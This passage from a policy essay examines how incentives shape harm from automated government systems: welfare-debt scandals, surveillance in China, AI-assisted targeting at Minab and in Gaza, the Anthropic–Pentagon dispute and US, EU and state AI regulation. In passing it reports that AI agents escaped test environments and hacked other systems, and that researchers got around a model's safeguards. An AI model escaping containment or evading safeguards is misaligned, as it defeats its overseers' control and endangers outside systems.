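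The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). At €30,000 each, that would come to at least €600 million. Politicians first wanted to be seen fighting fraud and later wanted to be seen helping victims, and neither aim gave officials an incentive to check each case carefully.

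Michigan came closer to fully automating fraud accusations. In October 2013, its unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. The agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The agency also used MiDAS to search six years of old claims, and automatically added large penalties to the debts of people accused of fraud.

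By August 2015, MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found a 93 percent error rate. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that rate applies to findings that no human had reviewed, so it is not the error rate for all cases.

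The victims sued in 2015, and the state contested the case until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek compensation. The state then settled for $20 million. About 40,000 people had faced computer-generated accusations, but only about 8,100 qualified for a share (AI Incident Database report). The settlement covered only people who had money or property taken on or after March 9, 2015. The agency had separately announced $20.8 million in refunds (Michigan Building Trades).

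Four people also sued the companies that designed and sold MiDAS, and settled for $180,000, or $45,000 each before legal costs (InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). The state's settlement averaged about $2,500 per person. If thousands of victims had won as much as those four, the contractors would have had a strong reason to build in better checks. The $180,000 they paid was less than 1% of the roughly $47 million that the system cost.

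### Would a company have been caught sooner?

Democratic governments can point out that courts, inquiries and journalists eventually exposed all three failures. Few companies have had to publish so much about their own mistakes. Voters also had some influence. Australia's Labor Party promised a Royal Commission into Robodebt and set one up after winning the 2022 election.

But these checks worked slowly, and several failed at first. Robodebt continued for more than four years, even though an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticized the system's usability, transparency and planning (*Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*). The Royal Commission later found that two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office, wasting one of the best chances to end the scheme. Elections did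 not stop it either. The governing coalition won in 2016, after promising further welfare savings, and again in 2019.

A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed the public and that the courts had offered no protection (NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024)).

Holding individuals responsible was harder still, as it often is when many people contribute to a decision. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading other officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

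There are reasons to think a private company would have been caught sooner, though nobody has measured this. A private creditor usually needs a court order before taking money from someone's bank account, so a judge might have seen the calculation early. Regulators may also be tougher on companies than on government agencies, as Konisky and Teodoro found with American environmental rules.

On the other hand, OpenAI's quick reversal of its flattering update is a poor guide to how quickly a company would correct false debts, because millions of people could see that problem at once. A letter demanding a false debt goes to one person, who may assume the mistake is their own. Companies can also settle lawsuits before anyone establishes what went wrong, as Character.AI and Google did. So although a company might have had to stop sooner, the public might have learned less about why it started.

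### What more capable systems would change

None of these cases involved powerful AI. Robodebt's crucial step was simple division, and officials knew it gave wrong answers. The cases are good evidence that public bodies under pressure to save money or fight fraud will impose false debts on people, and that warnings may not stop them. They are much weaker evidence of how often a more capable system would make mistakes.

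More capable AI could make such a scheme larger. Robodebt needed income records in a standard format, but a system that can read letters, bank statements and social media posts could look for discrepancies in almost anything. The system's mistakes would also be harder to challenge. The woman who lost her job could show where the averaging went wrong, which she could not do with a risk score from a model that nobody fully understands. Officials might defer to a confident, well-written explanation more readily than to a bare number.

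The same abilities could prevent errors. A capable system could read the woman's payslips, notice that they stopped halfway through the year, and ask her whether she had lost her job. Suppose it could check each of the 1,000 cases in the first example accurately for $30. The office would collect $200,000 and save $170,000 after paying for the checks, more than three times what it would save by checking by hand. But demanding money from everyone would appear to save $690,000, so an office judged on savings would still do that.

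The accurate system would save the office more money if it had to refund false debts and pay each victim more than $40 in compensation. Without that system, compensation would have to exceed $280 before careful checking became the better choice. Better AI can make it cheaper to treat people fairly, but an agency still needs a reason to use it that way.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended giving people a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, publishing the rules and algorithms behind those decisions, and considering a body to audit them. Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt's income averaging immediately. Publication would reveal less about a large language model, whose behavior does not follow a list of rules, so independent testing would matter more.

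### Buying AI to suppress protest

Governments also buy AI to watch people, and some want it to prevent protest. Because those governments intend to stop protesters, harm to protesters is collateral only for a company that just wants the contract. Surveillance cameras also record people who have never protested.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied this market in China. They collected records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found that these companies had about 28,000 contracts with police and other public security agencies. One required a company to supply a city police department with a system covering at least 30 million people.

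After unrest, local security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras. The increase in AI purchases was largest in the following quarter. Agencies that had bought more AI later hired fewer police and moved toward desk jobs that use the technology.

This pattern alone does not show that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but should have little other effect on what the police buy. The results were similar. To test whether the technology worked, they looked at periods when the weather favored protest and found that unrest rose less where security agencies had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

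The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that the contracts gave companies access to large amounts of government data, which they could use to train other products.

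Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. They infer the motive for a purchase from its timing because the contracts don't state the motive. The study covers facial recognition before 2021, so newer systems could have larger or smaller effects.

Still, the findings show an incentive that was missing from Robodebt. Robodebt lost money and embarrassed the government, which eventually had a reason to stop it. When surveillance works, a government that wants to stay in power has a reason to buy more, and its suppliers have a reason to improve it and sell it abroad. The people being watched may have no independent court or free election through which to object. State demand can stimulate innovation in democracies too. Beraja and colleagues cite American military research, which helped create the internet.

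## Military use and national security

A government that watches its own citizens may at least have to face them at an election or in court. When it goes to war, most of the people it endangers live in another country, so they cannot vote against it and can seldom sue. American law, for example, bars most claims for damage US forces cause in combat.

Commanders have good reasons to want to strike quickly. A missile launcher can fire or drive away while an analyst studies a photograph, and an enemy that loses its command posts in the first hours may never recover. Officers also fear fighting a rival whose software finds targets faster than theirs. If they bomb the wrong building, bystanders die, and the military holds most of the evidence and can keep it secret. But the military also has reasons to avoid such mistakes. They waste missiles and leave the real targets standing, allies may object,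 and few soldiers want to kill children.

In an invented example, a command has a list of 1,000 buildings to bomb, but 20 of them no longer have any military use. An analyst needs four hours to recheck a building against recent images and catches nine in ten of the outdated targets. Fifty analysts working ten-hour days can recheck 125 buildings a day:

| What the analysts recheck | Delay | Outdated targets bombed |
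|---|---|---|
| Every building | 8 days | 2 |
| As many as they can in a day, chosen at random | 1 day | About 18 |
| The 200 buildings with the oldest intelligence | Under 2 days | About 4 |

The last row assumes that those 200 buildings include 18 of the 20 outdated targets. Software that proposes targets in seconds makes the list longer without adding analysts, so rechecking becomes the slowest step and is tempting to skip. But software can also sort the list by the age of the intelligence, which in this example prevents most of the mistakes with a delay of less than two days.

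### What the law allows

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, does not forbid all collateral harm. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, but both accept the basic duties as customary law.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting. Under the treaty, an attacker who is unsure whether an army is using a school must presume that it is not. Targeting software typically produces a score, so somebody has to decide how high the score must be to permit an attack. A high score can also be wrong, for example because nobody has updated a record since the soldiers moved out.

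The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but not how many of their deaths a given target would justify. An army that sets a number in advance for a whole class of targets avoids making that judgment for each attack.

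Lawyers assess proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information at hand, not by what happened. A commander with no reason to think that children are in a building can destroy it without breaking the proportionality rule, which gives commanders an incentive not to look too closely. The duty of precaution is supposed to remove that incentive by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off the attack if they learn that the target is not military.

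How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances, which commanders partly create when they decide how many targets to hit on the first day. AI could make the duty to check targets both harder to meet and stricter. If software can compare a building with last month's satellite images in seconds, a commander can no longer say there was no time to check.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines surveillance and other intelligence to help identify targets. Newsweek reported in November that the system had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so they could have spent longer than that on each target. But according to a statement quoted by The Philadelphia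 Inquirer (2026), AI tools cut some steps from hours or even days to seconds.

At about 10:45 that morning, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. President Trump at first blamed Iran. No public evidence suggests that American officers knew they were aiming at a school.

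Within two weeks, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. Sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that American officers had believed the site was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that when targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency is old, officers are supposed to verify it with newer images. The agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which may be why nobody had looked at the site again.

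In July, CNN reported that senior officers had received warnings before the strike. Three sources said the officers had been warned in messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of the sources said commanders ignored the messages out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the alerts were in the Pentagon's own target-development software. If these accounts are right, the commanders faced a choice like the one in the invented example and chose speed. But the sources were anonymous, and officials facing an inquiry have a reason to blame their superiors.

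Soon after becoming defense secretary, Hegseth had drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to NPR. Its staff might have pressed for more checks. Shortly after the war began, he complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that interfere with winning. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the strike violated the laws of war even if nobody deliberately targeted a school, because the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions.

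AI's contribution is harder to determine. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that people involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes these findings, but its headline names only AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could all be true, because a program can work as designed and still pass on an outdated record that a hurried officer accepts.

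The same kind of mistake happened long before such software existed. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officials had placed a Yugoslav military agency at the wrong address and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. China was powerful enough to demand compensation, but families in Minab have little prospect of doing the same.

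Anthropic's model Claude was also part of the targeting process. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude. Anthropic therefore cannot find out whether Claude contributed to the strike unless the Pentagon tells the company.

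The Pentagon has told the public very little. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, in April. An official told CNN that the findings had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no publication until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. The findings were still secret on November 26. The delay could reflect a thorough inquiry,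 or reluctance to publish results that could embarrass the people deciding when to release them.

### Lavender in Gaza

Unlike Maven, whose alleged error at Minab concerned a building, the Israeli system Lavender rated people. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

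According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list had little or no connection to the armed groups. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 37,000 hours, or about a year's work for 18 analysts. That is a small amount of work for an army, though it would have seemed larger to officers under orders to find more targets quickly.

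The officers also said that early in the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. These limits could matter much more than the software's accuracy. At a 10 percent error rate, 100 strikes on supposed junior militants would kill ten misidentified men, while a limit of 15 civilians per strike would permit up to 1,500 other deaths. Even a perfectly accurate version of Lavender would not have changed that limit, because people set it.

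The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said that analysts must verify every target independently, that commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians in each strike, and that it does not attack when that harm would be excessive.

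Both accounts say that a person approves each target, but they differ mainly on what that person did. A rule requiring independent verification does not prove that officers followed it, and testimony from six anonymous officers does not show what happened in every unit. If an officer had only 20 seconds, blaming that officer for a mistaken strike would fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because the decision that mattered was how much time to allow.

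### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to an army could refuse to support uses it considers too dangerous, as Anthropic tried to do. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

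In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could learn about Americans. If he was right about the law, a promise to use AI only lawfully would protect people less than it appears to.

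On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats were inconsistent because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

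Anthropic refused on February 26. Trump's ban on its products in federal agencies came the next day, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts:

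| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the company need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

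In the California case, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The company showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Two days after writing the memo, the official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

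In April, the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation during the war. It weighed national security against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority answered the point about access to Claude by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use an old model forever. It held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

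On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that they would probably agree to rehear the case. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

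### Whose limits prevailed?

Anthropic has so far kept its limits, but the Pentagon has avoided them by turning to other suppliers, which no one disputes it may do. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". A single company's refusal protects people only if its competitors also refuse, or if its product is much better than theirs.

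The designation also made refusal far more expensive. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of its annualized revenue in late 2026. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Another supplier that objects to a military use now has to consider the cost of a designation as well as the value of the contract.

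The Pentagon wanted Anthropic, its contractor, to serve one principal, the elected government, but Anthropic also answers to its shareholders and its stated public purpose. Foreign civilians are not principals in this arrangement, and Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude did little to protect them. The limit on surveillance covers only Americans, and the limit on autonomous weapons does not apply when a person approves the strike. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, it could have used Claude in the same way on the day of the Minab strike.

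Supporters of the Pentagon's position stress democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations. The appeals court also took this danger seriously, describing a prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing missions to fail. If that happened in battle, soldiers and the civilians they were protecting could die. But American voters cannot judge uses they never hear about, and they may care less about deaths in Minab than at home.

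### Could AI save civilian lives?

Someone could accept all of this and still want armies to use more AI, because tired analysts make mistakes too. With better intelligence, a commander can choose a smaller bomb, wait for a family to leave, or notice a playground beside a supposed barracks. A faster campaign may also end a war sooner. In the invented example, the full recheck prevents about 16 more mistaken strikes than the one-day recheck, but it gives the enemy another week to use any missile launchers on the list.

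This argument is strongest for targets that can move or shoot. It is weaker for a building that has been on file for years, although waiting gives the people inside time to leave and loses the element of surprise. A command could also strike the launchers first while analysts recheck the buildings.

An army can use the same intelligence to spare bystanders or to strike when they are in danger. The Israeli officers told Abraham that another system alerted them when marked men were at home, and that the army often bombed them there because it was easier. The army could have used the same alerts to decide when to wait. Greater precision can also lead commanders to order more strikes. If it cuts civilian deaths from 0.6 to 0.3 per strike, but commanders carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 60 to 90. The extra strikes save lives overall only if they shorten the war enough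 or prevent enough enemy attacks.

Another defense of military AI is that if the United States holds back while China or Russia does not, the side that cares least about civilians may win the next war. As in the race models, each state could prefer mutual restraint and still refuse to go first. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning, since it tells investors that it wants to help free societies counter authoritarian uses of AI.

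Fear of a rival justifies some risks better than others. Spending two more days rechecking old files on Iran would have done little to help China or Russia. But a country that obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons while its rival did not could be at a serious disadvantage, because a drone that waits for a human's approval may lose to one that does not. States could reduce that danger by accepting the same limits, but each would need a way to detect cheating, which is harder with software than with missiles because software is easier to hide.

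### Who holds the evidence

With better records, researchers could largely determine whether AI-supported targeting kills more or fewer civilians. They would need to compare civilian deaths in strikes on similar targets with and without AI support. They would also need to know how old the intelligence was, how long analysts spent checking it, and how often people rejected the software's proposals or ignored its warnings. A simple comparison of death rates would mislead if commanders used AI mostly for easy targets, or mostly on the days of heaviest fighting. It would be fairer to compare units that received the software early with similar units that received it later.

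The American and Israeli militaries hold most of these records. Journalists and human rights groups can learn a good deal without them, as the Associated Press did when it reconstructed the Minab strike from videos, open sources and interviews. But they cannot see which warnings a commander opened or what Maven displayed beside the school's coordinates. Congress can demand that information for American strikes, in secret session if necessary. Armies have a legitimate reason to hide their methods from enemies, so their secrecy does not prove that AI has made civilian deaths more common. However, they could publish totals and error rates without revealing how they find targets.

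## When the regulator also wants to win

The Pentagon holds the evidence about a technology it wants to keep using. The rest of the government has a similar conflict of interest, because officials who could restrict AI also want the growth, tax revenue and investment it brings, and a lead over China.

The public is the principal and the government is its agent. Voters can see whether the economy grew, but not whether the risk of a catastrophe fell from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. A president facing an election is therefore like the manager whose employer measures revenue but not caution. Voters would quickly see the drawbacks of holding back a model, but they wouldn't notice if doing so had prevented a disaster.

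A government that wants to win the AI race may regulate lightly even without lobbying. In September 2026, President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and added that he would not slow AI down, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). Light regulation may still serve the public, which also gains from growth and might suffer if a hostile state took the lead. But most Americans seem to want a different balance. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The poll doesn't show how much growth people would give up for a slower pace, and some respondents may have been thinking more about jobs or data centers than catastrophes.

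### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $6 billion of expected harm a year and cost five AI developers $400 million each, or $2 billion in total. If that harm would be spread evenly across 260 million American adults, the rule is worth about $23 a year to each of them.

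One developer believes that a $20 million lobbying campaign would make the rule ten percentage points less likely to pass. That is worth $40 million to the developer in the first year alone, so the developer pays for the campaign even if the other four do nothing. The adults could easily outspend the developer, since 50 cents from each would raise $130 million. But no one person's 50 cents will change the outcome, and people who keep their money get the same protection if the rule passes. The rule may therefore fail even though it would prevent three times as much harm as it costs.

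People organize more easily when they know they will be affected. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Residents near a planned data center know who they are and can meet one another, but people whom an AI system will one day mistake for debtors can't organize beforehand because they don't know it will happen to them.

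An industry can also gain influence after a law passes. Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline). The existing trunk carriers benefited from strict rules rather than weak ones, because strict rules kept competitors out.

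AI companies could likewise seek mild rules for themselves or heavy rules for their rivals. In a comment on the online essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of rules to reduce extinction risk had not thought much about how regulatory capture could make that risk worse.

### A voluntary framework

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly opposed new AI rules. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected organizations. Officials then drafted an executive order asking developers to let the government examine such models before release.

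Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but changed his mind hours beforehand, saying he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) wrote that his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the cut followed lobbying.

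Lobbying may have mattered less than its timing suggests. A president who already fears losing a race needs little persuading, and records of the lobbying cannot show what he would have done without it.

The government sets out competing aims in its order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It promises to protect the country from new threats, avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and enhance America's "global AI dominance". The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license.

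The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this arrangement could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The focus on cyberattacks also leaves out most of the harms that incentives might cause to bystanders. For example, the arrangement would not cover a model that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud unless the model was also good at hacking.

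### From a request to an order

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's new model, and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

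Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. It argued that other models could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

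The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and he also mentioned strengthening America's lead.

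OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration approved a wider launch in July. Critics with different politics described the result as a form of licensing. The Center for American Progress titled its piece *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* refers to "an ad hoc licensing regime".

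Regulatory capture alone doesn't easily explain these events. A regulator that served the industry would be unlikely to force a leading company to withdraw its best product for 19 days. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had backed Trump heavily and was now shaken, with some people in it wishing for the kind of regulation his predecessor favored.

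But a government can be tough on companies without giving much weight to bystanders. Chatham House notes that restricting a model just before release does not slow work on the next one. The ban on foreign access also shut out safety institutes in allied countries, which might have found problems the Americans missed.

Secrecy creates a further danger. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by October 13 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). The Center for American Progress warns that under unpublished rules, a president could block one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. It does not claim this has happened, and it accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the administration was already fighting Anthropic in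 court over military contracts. A developer that fears political punishment may put more effort into pleasing the president than into making its models safer.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require public criteria for such restrictions and a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. These rules would make favoritism easier to detect. But requiring the government to show ongoing harm could also delay action until a model had hurt someone, when acting earlier would do the most good.

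### Europe and China

Under the European Union's published rules, the European Commission has had explicit power since August 2, 2026, to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

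According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, so the new powers may not apply to them.

The EU has been easing other duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It presented the delay as part of a plan to make European business more competitive. The EU is stricter with frontier models, whose leading developers are mostly American, than with high-risk systems, where the costs of regulation fall on many European firms. This is consistent with a regulator that also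 wants growth, but the Commission might have made the same choices because it considers frontier models more dangerous.

Europe's power also has limits. Its regulators can keep a model out of their market, but they cannot make the US government let them examine one. In early June, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but American export controls took it away days later.

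China has proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in October. They would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of those models through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would also keep valuable technology away from China's rivals, so they are weak evidence of how much the government values safety.

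### Overriding the states

American states have passed many of the binding AI rules that Congress has not. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order curbing their power to regulate AI. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then.

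In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would override certain state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the two backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act's requirements would vary with the size of the developer.

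There are good arguments for a single national law, since developers sell the same model everywhere and the damage can cross state lines. But in Olson's terms, one legislature is cheaper to lobby than 50. If Congress overrides the states and then adopts a weak standard, people in states with strong laws will have less protection than before.

### Money in the midterm elections

AI companies' executives and investors also tried to influence who would write these laws. Super PACs, which are groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, spent $79 million of AI money on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Stan. Most of it came from two networks with different aims:

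| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
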